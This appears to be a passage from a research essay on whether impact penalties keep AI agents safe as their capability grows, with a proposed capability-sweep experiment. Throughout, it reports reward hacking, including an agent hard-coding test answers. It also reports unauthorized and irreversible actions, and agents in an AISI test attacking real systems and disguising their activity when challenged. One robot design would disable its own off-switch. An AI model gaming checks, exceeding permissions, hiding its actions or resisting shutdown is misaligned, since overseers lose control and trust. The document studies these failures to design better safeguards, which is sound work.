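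Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty, related to impact penalties, that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour. It had an effect similar to stopping training early. At any given distance from the original behaviour, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

### When does ability help?

Recent experiments have given mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the AI Safety Gridworlds as text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the levels. In one level, a shortcut lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, but a hidden safety score penalizes it either way. After training, the models with 7 billion parameters scored about 25 on reward and 10 on safety in two runs out of three, and the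 model with 14 billion scored about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both, but the gap was about the same. There was no such gap before training.

On another level, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. Models of both sizes instead learned to step back and forth over one square, which earned about 22 points of reward but a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao had to stop training the largest model early on both levels, so its behavior might have changed with more training.

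*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging trend in coding agents. It gave them 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, though even the best scored lower on these than on the visible ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

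The gap in this experiment reflects both cheating and incompetence, since a weak model may try to build a working database and fail. A difference between the tasks may also explain much of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues. In SpecBench, an honest program passes every visible test, so an agent that can write one has nothing to gain from cheating. In the traffic task, even the most skilled honest driver scores lower than one that never merges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) claims that the risks of exploiting flawed rewards scale directly with capability, but that seems too simple if better agents sometimes no longer need to cheat.

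Under an impact penalty, greater skill makes an agent safer if it can do the job with little measured impact, but less safe if building a subagent scores higher than the best honest plan. Long tasks may make the second case more common. In SpecBench, the worst gap was 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000, and giving agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably close it.

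An agent may also need to understand how it is scored before it can exploit the score. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in its coding environment, visible cheating appeared only in models above a certain size, and only once a model could predict what the automatic checker would accept. Tests on smaller models in that environment would have found no cheating.

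### Three ways to cause a side effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Tuesday's meeting, and it cancels the whole weekly series. The agent may not have detected that the meeting belonged to a series, or it may have detected this and gone ahead anyway. Or it may be no more careless than last year's model, which couldn't have cancelled the series because it could only read the calendar.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. AUP does nothing for an agent that didn't notice the series, but it could help one that noticed and went ahead, if training on the penalty taught it to hold back. If what changed is the agent's reach, narrower permissions are the obvious fix.

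Mistakes like this are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded every change that the user hadn't authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The table compares larger and smaller models from the same developers.

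| Model | Runs with unauthorized changes | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.4% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.4% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.4% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.4% | 92.0% |

The larger OpenAI and Google models made far fewer unauthorized changes, as one would expect from Turner's premise. The Claude models differ by only two tasks. But the larger model in each pair also achieved slightly fewer goals, so some of the improvement may come from doing less.

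The models made unauthorized changes more often when the records were connected. They did so in 22.1% of runs where the target belonged to a series or thread and 21.0% where related records were in another tool, compared with 9.4% where the target stood alone. This slightly resembles Turner's idea that weak agents miss connections, although he meant connections between an agent's abilities, not between records. Ambiguous requests also account for many of the unauthorized changes. When two emails fitted the user's description, the models often picked one despite an instruction to ask, and stronger models didn't necessarily ask more.

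The benchmark counts any change the user didn't permit, however trivial. Other benchmarks also have to decide which changes fall within the user's permission. For example, under the criteria in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), making a script executable may be part of the job, but letting everyone on the computer edit it generally isn't.

A weak agent can also look safe because it can't finish what it starts. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that a sensible agent would question or refuse, and concluded that the smaller models appeared safer only because they were less capable. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar case on the off-switch level. One model got a high safety score for not resisting shutdown, but it had misidentified the shutdown square as an object to collect, and after being switched off it inferred that it must have picked the object up.

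### Do stronger models see more consequences?

The nearest thing to a direct test of the 2018 prediction would be to ask models of different capability to predict what an action will do. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) did this for an unusual kind of side effect, the unexpected behaviour a language model picks up from training data. Machine-learning researchers predicted these effects with 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The most capable language models did better than the researchers, but larger models weren't reliably more accurate than smaller ones. This is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, because predicting how a dataset will change a network is very different from predicting how an email will affect a customer.

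Models also miss consequences that they seem able to work out. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) gave models pictures and requests with a danger hidden in the situation. Even the strongest models often failed to spot it. Giving models a written safety policy for the type of danger typically cut the rate of complete failures by at least 20%, which suggests that a lack of reasoning ability wasn't the only cause.

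*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) reports a similar result from making an agent check itself. Before each action that would change something, the agent predicts the effect, lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong, and checks for them without changing anything. It acts only if it confirms none of them. On difficult tasks in simulated apps, this raised success rates over the best alternative by 14.9 percentage points for a model that was already reasoning at length, and by 25.2 points for the same model without that reasoning. The paper measures task completion, not side effects, but the method works by catching wrong actions before the agent takes them.

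AUP's formula assumes the agent does this checking, but language-model agents don't do it by default, so giving them a good world model isn't enough. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents were reluctant to use a simulator that could show them the results of an action. Others used it badly, for instance by simulating only one possible future or by trusting their own confident reasoning over the simulation.

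### Knowing and doing it anyway

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a harm becomes apparent only when the agent combines facts from different screens. For example, an email might mention that a guest uses a wheelchair, and several screens later the agent is about to book that guest a room up a flight of stairs. The agents read the facts but didn't connect them unless they used extended reasoning, and even then they took the harmful action. When the experimenters showed the models the same pages and asked about possible problems, the models flagged most of the harms they went on to cause.

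This result fits poorly with the 2018 prediction. With extra reasoning, the agents made the connection they had been missing, as Turner expected more capable agents to do, but the harm still happened. His formula would have penalized them for a foreseen loss of ability, but these agents had no such penalty.

The experimenters also stopped some runs just before the final click and asked the agent whether the action should go ahead. When the crucial fact was in the website's own record, the agents said to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks, and harmful bookings fell by 17–27 percentage points. When the fact was in an email they had read earlier, they said to stop in only 2–14%. Asking just before the action therefore helps, but much less when the answer depends on something the agent read several screens earlier. A penalty that relied on the agent's own estimates would probably have the same weakness.

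It may be hard to turn better judgement into better behaviour. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes models of three different designs that correctly judged an action should be blocked and still preferred to take it. When the experimenters altered the models' internal signals, changes that strongly affected the stated judgement had a much smaller and less reliable effect on which action the model preferred. Training a model to recognize side effects may therefore improve its descriptions of them without stopping it from causing them.

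In other settings, reasoning does close the gap between what models know and what they do. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured how often models knew that a task needed a tool but failed to use one, minus how often they made the opposite mistake. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one large Qwen model and 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering. But using a needed tool helps finish the task, while avoiding a side effect often means leaving it unfinished, so training that rewards finished tasks would encourage only the tool use.

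Some agents take irreversibility into account. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents would act on incomplete records. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents acted more often when the action could be undone, by 21 to 44 percentage points. But agents still took many irreversible actions. In 63% of the runs where one model made an irreversible cancellation, it told the user only afterwards that another entry had matched the request.

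It is hard to say how many failures happen because agents don't foresee harm and how many happen because they foresee it but don't avoid it. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), unsafe actions most often happened because the agent didn't recognize the risk and carried out the request. Even when a small Llama model did recognize a risk, about half of its actions were still unsafe. Failure to recognize risk still seems to be the larger problem in that benchmark, but in SEAM the models could identify most of the harm when asked. The split depends partly on whether experimenters count a harm as foreseen if the agent would identify it when asked, or only if the agent thinks of it unprompted.

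### Measuring reach

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how much language-model agents control. They used a version of empowerment, the measure that Amodei and colleagues criticized with the example of the electricity button:

empowerment = average of I(action; later state | current state)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information the agent's action gives about what happens later. If the same thing will happen whatever the agent does, its empowerment is zero. Attainable utility assumes the agent acts perfectly, but this version depends on how the agent actually behaves.

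In simulated customer service for an airline, empowerment rose with the size of the model, from 0.59 for 1.5 billion parameters to 0.71 for 7 billion and 0.74 for 32 billion. In a simulated shop, the smallest model scored highest and the largest scored lowest. All three models failed at least 93% of the tasks there. The smaller ones invented many invalid commands, and the measure counted the resulting variety of error messages as control. In the shop, a penalty based on this measure would therefore penalize the least competent agent most. That fits Turner's view that such penalties are harder to get working in weak agents, though for a reason he didn't give.

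The measure did detect one important gain in access. Song and colleagues set up a shop's website so that an agent had to find an administrator's name and password before it could do its job. Their estimate averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for invalid ones (the estimate is approximate and can go below zero). GPT-4o failed to log in when it couldn't remember its previous step. With that small improvement, it logged in on 137 of 182 tasks, which gave it access to a large part of the website.

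An impact penalty would have to allow this login, since the task required it, and still discourage others. Song and colleagues note that the measure doesn't capture influence over what other agents believe or decide. One model's score was also misleadingly high because the model went to the real internet in 40% of its runs on a simulated discussion site.

Sometimes an agent causes no harm only because it lacks the means. One model in *AgentAbstain* (2026) tried to transfer $5 million on a doubtful instruction, and the transfer failed because the account didn't have enough money. In another test, the same model didn't ask for confirmation before deleting every file in a folder, including the archive copy it had just made.

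### Unsanctioned actions in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models before their release. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes cybersecurity tests in which agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to publicly used software, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

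Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used things it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety filters and given the agents open internet access, which isn't how the public gets these models.

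The most serious case is hard to explain as a failure to foresee the effects. When someone challenged the agent, it changed its earlier activity to look harmless, so it apparently had some idea of how people would react. But AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how strongly they believed they were in a fictional test. An agent that expects an action to affect only a simulation has mispredicted its impact, even if it understands every other detail.

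The agents were trying to complete their assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed, so they were like an agent whose best honest plan scores badly. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain their behavior, because some agents acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

Open internet access made the actions possible. AISI had accepted the risk of such access with earlier generations of models. The permissions stayed much the same as the agents became better at using them, and AISI says it didn't revisit its decision quickly enough.

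## What would a penalty need in order to hold from sub-human to human level?

Designers who set up an impact penalty for a weak agent and leave it in place for a stronger one would repeat AISI's mistake with internet access. The failures at both ends of the range suggest five requirements:

1. When the agent is unsure what an action will do, its error should make the penalty too large, not too small.
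2. The auxiliary goals should suit what the agent understands, and designers should know when to change them.
3. Whatever estimates the impact should improve as fast as whatever makes the plans.
4. Power should still count if the agent passes it to a subagent or hides it by restricting itself.
5. Designers should test the penalty at every level of ability they mean to use, raising one ability at a time.

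None of the proposals below meets all five.

### Erring towards caution

The weak agent in the corridor took the master key because it was confident and wrong. Suppose its designers train four estimators instead of one. Three classify the key as ordinary and give a penalty of 1/4. The fourth assigns some probability to the key opening every room and gives a penalty of 1. When λ is 2, the agent still takes the key if it uses the average penalty, about 0.44, but leaves it alone if it uses the largest.

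Using more estimators also produces more false alarms. If each estimator has an independent 10% chance of misclassifying an ordinary key as a master key, the agent refuses 10% of ordinary keys with one estimator, 34% with four, and 65% with ten. The method also fails if no estimator detects the danger, which could easily happen with four estimators trained on the same data.

Nayebi suggests increasing the weight on safety whenever the agent's uncertainty jumps. This helps with effects the agent considers possible but is unsure about. But the weight multiplies the estimated penalty, so increasing it changes nothing when the estimate is zero.

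An unsure agent can also ask someone. A commenter on Garrabrant's post compared weak AI systems to a guard dog that bites a police officer it mistakes for an intruder. Owners deal with this by training the dog or keeping it on a lead until a person approves. Doing the same with an agent takes people's time, and it only works if the person can see the effect the agent missed.

### When to change the auxiliary goals

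Turner left open when designers should switch from hand-picked auxiliary goals to random ones. Gradually adding random goals to the hand-picked ones can weaken the penalty. If the only auxiliary goal is to have an intact vase, breaking the vase has a penalty of 1. If designers add 99 random goals that don't depend on the vase, the average penalty falls to 0.01.

Designers could instead keep the sets of goals separate, calculate a penalty from each and use the larger. Random goals would then only add protection, and nobody would have to choose when to switch. But whichever set was stricter would limit the agent, so it would do less.

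The designers would need evidence before dropping the hand-picked goals altogether. A second team could hide side effects in test levels without telling the designers what they were. The designers would switch to the random goals once these detected the hidden effects as reliably as the hand-picked ones. If the random goals missed 1% of such effects, they would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test with 300 hidden effects.

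A commenter on Garrabrant's post, who had their own alignment scheme, also relied on such tests. The commenter argued that scaling down matters less if people can verify that a component is well above the level of failure. In the corridor, the threshold is a probability of 1/3, so an agent that gives the master-key possibility 0.9 is well above it.

This is a good reply when the agent's job is fixed. But the level at which AUP fails depends on what the agent can act on, so an agent with a wide margin in the corridor may have none once it gets the password to a database. Designers would have to repeat the tests each time the agent got a new tool. Another commenter, drawing on the study of complex systems, was wary even of properties that look robust, because they usually hold only across some orders of magnitude.

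The discussion of the Conjecture post *Robustness to scaling down more important than I thought* includes a suggestion to call the property robustness to catastrophic failure in one part of a design. That name better describes what happened with the database. The agent could have been good at nearly everything and still have deleted the customer table because it was wrong about one fact.

### Who should estimate the impact?

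If the agent uses one world model for both planning and the penalty, the two improve together. The agent can't deliberately use an effect that its model doesn't contain, so the penalty can count any effect the agent plans to use. The drawback is that the penalty also misses any side effect the model fails to predict.

A separate estimator can use information the agent doesn't have. For example, a company's record of which systems use which table would have stopped the deletion. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows such an estimator because it accepts scores from any source in place of the agent's Q-values.

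But a planner searching for low-impact plans may choose one whose impact a separate estimator underestimates. Suppose that many harmful plans have the same true impact, and that the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the planner compares 100 of these plans, the lowest estimate will be about 0.25 too low on average. If it compares a million, the lowest will be about 0.49 too low. So a planner that compares more plans is likely to find a larger underestimate, even if the estimator is just as accurate.

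This is a failure of robustness to relative scale. The commenter who favoured verification thought their own scheme might need only the weak assumption that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. Designers could apply this by retraining the estimator after each small improvement in the planner. Someone replied that when two sides of a game have different jobs, training may improve one faster than the other. The commenter agreed that these were the interesting cases and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough.

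Impact estimation is one of these cases, since the estimator has to be right about every plan to keep the planner from finding one that gets past it. Designers would therefore have to keep measuring how often the planner beats the estimator, as well as retraining on a schedule. Using the larger of the agent's estimate and the separate one would catch some impacts that either alone would miss, but it would take more computation and produce more refusals.

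### Measuring people's power instead

The subagent loophole exists because AUP counts only the first agent's abilities. Designers could avoid having to define a subagent by measuring what people can achieve instead. If the agent's actions lead to people losing options, their measured power falls, whether the direct cause is a robot, a program or a boulder.

In 2018, Turner considered penalizing changes in what people can achieve, but he thought this was complicated and that using the agent's abilities as a proxy gave better behaviour. Shah added that an AI penalized for any such change would never help anyone.

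Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid Shah's problem by making the robot's only goal to increase human power. Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), also mentions giving a robot some other goal and forbidding it to let their measure of long-term human power fall. That would be close to an impact penalty that counts only people's losses. They warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy.

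In the 2026 version, with its suggested setting, one person's power is

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is the chance that the person would reach goal g if they wanted to, reduced for delay, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. Someone who can choose any one of eight outcomes for certain has 3 bits of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 4 × (1/2)² = 1 inside the logarithm and so 0 bits. The robot doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has.

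Heitzig and Potham then combine people's power so that losses to the weakest count most. A setting called ξ controls how strongly, and choosing its value is a moral decision. This weighting guarantees that no gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people, each starting with one bit, can make up for taking away someone's last bit. A ξ of 1 protects that last bit against the gains of one other person, and protecting it against the gains of a million others takes a ξ of about 20.

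The measure handles self-imposed restrictions well. Under AUP, a robot can lower its penalty by disabling one of its own moves. With this measure, it gets credit for restricting itself only if that helps people, for instance when it promises to respond to a command in a fixed way so that they can plan around it. But nothing in the measure limits the robot's own power. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot doing research might gain more power than people do, because only the robot understands some of its findings.

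The 2025 paper tested a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door kept a person from most of the squares. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows the objective can produce useful help, but the gridworld gave a more capable robot little to exploit.

This approach looks worse than AUP at preserving the off-switch. For most settings, the robot lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It may disable the pause button too if its help adds too much to their power. A more capable robot would probably add more and so have more reason to resist being paused, which is a serious problem for a method meant to hold as abilities grow.

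Weak agents would also have trouble, because the robot has to predict how people will behave when they pursue each goal, as well as model the world. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of people could lead to wishful thinking. They also expect the robot might mislead people about one another when false beliefs would help those people reach their goals. They limit how hard the robot maximizes, since the measure will almost certainly miss something, and ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach. The 2026 paper leaves large-scale methods and tests to later work.

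### Ranking caution above the task

Nayebi's agent can act, ask a person for approval or switch itself off. It adds up its five scores, with weights meant to keep them in order of priority. The impact score subtracts

(1/k) · Σᵢ |expected uᵢ now − expected uᵢ after acting|

where k is the number of auxiliary measures.

Each uᵢ in this formula describes the state of the world, such as whether the off-switch works, whereas Turner's formula measures how well the agent could do at a goal. Lost abilities therefore count only if designers build them into one of the measures. Unlike Turner's formula, this one also assumes that the world would stand still if the agent did nothing, so it can penalize the agent for changes that other people make, as the starting-state baseline does in the sushi example.

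Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round. With the right weights, the best policy always asks for approval, tells the truth, keeps the off-switch working and has zero measured impact. For the last of these, the proof needs

impact weight > (2B/c) × task weight

where B is the largest size of the task score and c is the smallest impact above zero.

In the paint example, B is 1 and c is 1/4, so impact must count more than eight times as much as the task. Spilling the paint then incurs a penalty of more than 2 and gains at most 1. An agent that could propose doing nothing would never propose painting the square. This ranking rules out the omelette, which an ordinary penalty does not.

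The condition also gets harder to meet as the agent learns to foresee smaller effects. If the smallest impact it can foresee is a one-in-a-million shift in one of ten measures, c is one ten-millionth and the impact weight has to be over 20 million times the task weight. The proof assumes that the penalty can take only a finite number of values, so that there is a smallest one.

Another theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors in the agent's learned scores and in its planning. It limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact above zero. But designers can meet its conditions by adjusting the weights only if the discount factor γ is low. For the impact score, γ must be below c/(2 + c), which is 1/3 when c is 1 and 1/9 when c is 1/4. At γ = 1/3, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a fifty-thousandth of an immediate one. AUP worked best in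 the gridworlds with γ at about 0.996. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards (capping their size) but doesn't work out how much clipping would be enough.

The limit on failures also weakens quickly as tasks get longer. At γ = 0.3, the theorem multiplies the agent's errors by about 176 for five rounds and about 73,000 for ten. A useful guarantee for a long task would therefore need extremely accurate scores.

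Nayebi defines the command that creates subagents so that each one inherits all five objectives. This covers copies made with that command, but not a boulder or a scheduled script. He also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether a tampered-with agent will ever break the rules, though it is still possible to check a limited number of steps.

The ranking has a clear advantage for weak agents. The off-switch and the need for approval don't depend on the impact score, so a bad estimate is less likely to lead directly to harm. Nayebi says that existing impact signals work in chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and that agents working for hours with tools will need richer training data.

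### Can any penalty meet every requirement?

Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that an impact measure probably can't be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still leave the AI able to do useful things. He thought impact and value were too different for one to stand in for the other.

One of Shah's examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Suppose people had cared enormously that no machine should beat them at Go. Building AlphaGo would then have been a catastrophe, although it changed very little in the world. A measure that didn't take people's values into account would have to either allow AlphaGo or forbid many harmless projects that change the world just as little. Shah also doubted that an AUP agent could safely design a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that it would either refuse or find a catastrophic plan.

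Turner replied that nobody had yet described a catastrophe with a low objective impact, or a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. He thought false beliefs about what was impossible had already held back work on impact measures. He also argued that AUP picks up some information about values without learning them, because people are more likely to switch the agent off if they dislike what it does.

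Shah liked this last point but thought it made AUP less independent of values, and that it captured only part of what people want. For example, an AUP agent couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping people out, even if it knew they would want it to. He admitted he hadn't proved his claim, but he wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain clearly why the argument didn't apply to it.

The proposals above fit Shah's claim, though a few examples can't prove it. Hand-picked goals and ξ both depend on what people value. Nayebi's ranking gives up usefulness whenever the task requires some impact.

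However, Shah was assuming a strongly superintelligent AI, which would find any plan the designers had missed, and he said he was happy to consider other cases. A penalty that has to work only up to human level needs to stop only the plans a human-level agent could find. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports this distinction with a theorem. Unless designers put an astronomical amount of information into the reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will cause a catastrophe. If the agent's capability is limited enough, the same imperfect reward can still make it more useful than an agent with no information about what people want. Task reward minus a penalty is also a reward, so the result should apply to it. But the result doesn't establish whether a human-level agent's capability is limited enough.

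### A capability-sweep test

An experiment could address that question by extending the corridor into a small simulated building with ordinary keys, master keys, fragile objects, a caretaker, an off-switch and deliveries that arrive later. Every task would have a low-impact solution, so that the agent never had to choose between harm and failure. The experimenters would generate a new building for each run to keep the agent from memorizing the answers.

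They would fix the penalty formula, λ and the auxiliary goals, and then vary four abilities.

| Ability | Settings |
|---|---|
| World model | Knows 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the causes and effects in the building |
| Planning horizon | Looks 2, 10, 50 or 200 steps ahead when estimating auxiliary values |
| Search | Compares 10, 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million plans |
| Reach | Doors and keys; these plus email and the off-switch; all of these plus robot parts and a way to disable its own moves |

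Starting from a middle setting and changing one ability at a time gives 13 agents. Testing each agent in 300 buildings, with and without the penalty, takes 7,800 runs. A loophole that an agent uses in 1% of buildings has about a 95% chance of showing up in 300. The experimenters should then try combinations of abilities, since an agent with good search and a poor world model may be worse than the results from changing one ability at a time suggest. The task horizon should stay fixed, because the 2019 experiments changed both horizons together.

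For each run, they would record:

- the penalty that the agent estimated
- the correct penalty, which they can calculate from the simulator
- the harm done, and the power gained by the agent and anything it created
- whether the agent finished the task

A gap between the estimated and correct penalties means that the agent misjudged the effects of its actions. If the correct penalty is low but the harm is high, the agent has found a loophole in the penalty, perhaps by accident. Weak agents often do little harm simply because they fail, so each agent needs to be compared with an otherwise identical agent without the penalty. The useful measures are the share of the unpenalized agent's harm that the penalty prevents and the share of tasks that the penalized agent still finishes.

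People would also have to work in the same buildings with the same tools, so that "human level" has a definite meaning. The experimenters could then state the 2018 prediction precisely before they started. For example, they could predict that at some setting below human level, the penalty will prevent at least 95% of the harm while the agent still does most of its tasks, and that this will hold at every higher setting up to human level.

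| Result as abilities rise | What it would mean for the prediction |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented rises to 95% below the human mark and stays there | Supported |
| It rises to 95%, then falls before the human mark while estimates stay accurate | Refuted by loopholes |
| It is just as high for agents with poor world models | Refuted for weak agents |
| It never reaches 95%, even with accurate estimates | Refuted, because the formula measures the wrong thing |

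Experimenters should first test planners that calculate the formula directly, because they can set these planners' abilities exactly. They could then use a text version of the building to test language models trained on the same penalty. Those results would be harder to interpret, because a larger model usually improves in several ways at once and may not have learned to take the penalty into account at all. A success with either kind of agent would cover only the loopholes possible in the building, so it would be weaker evidence than a failure.
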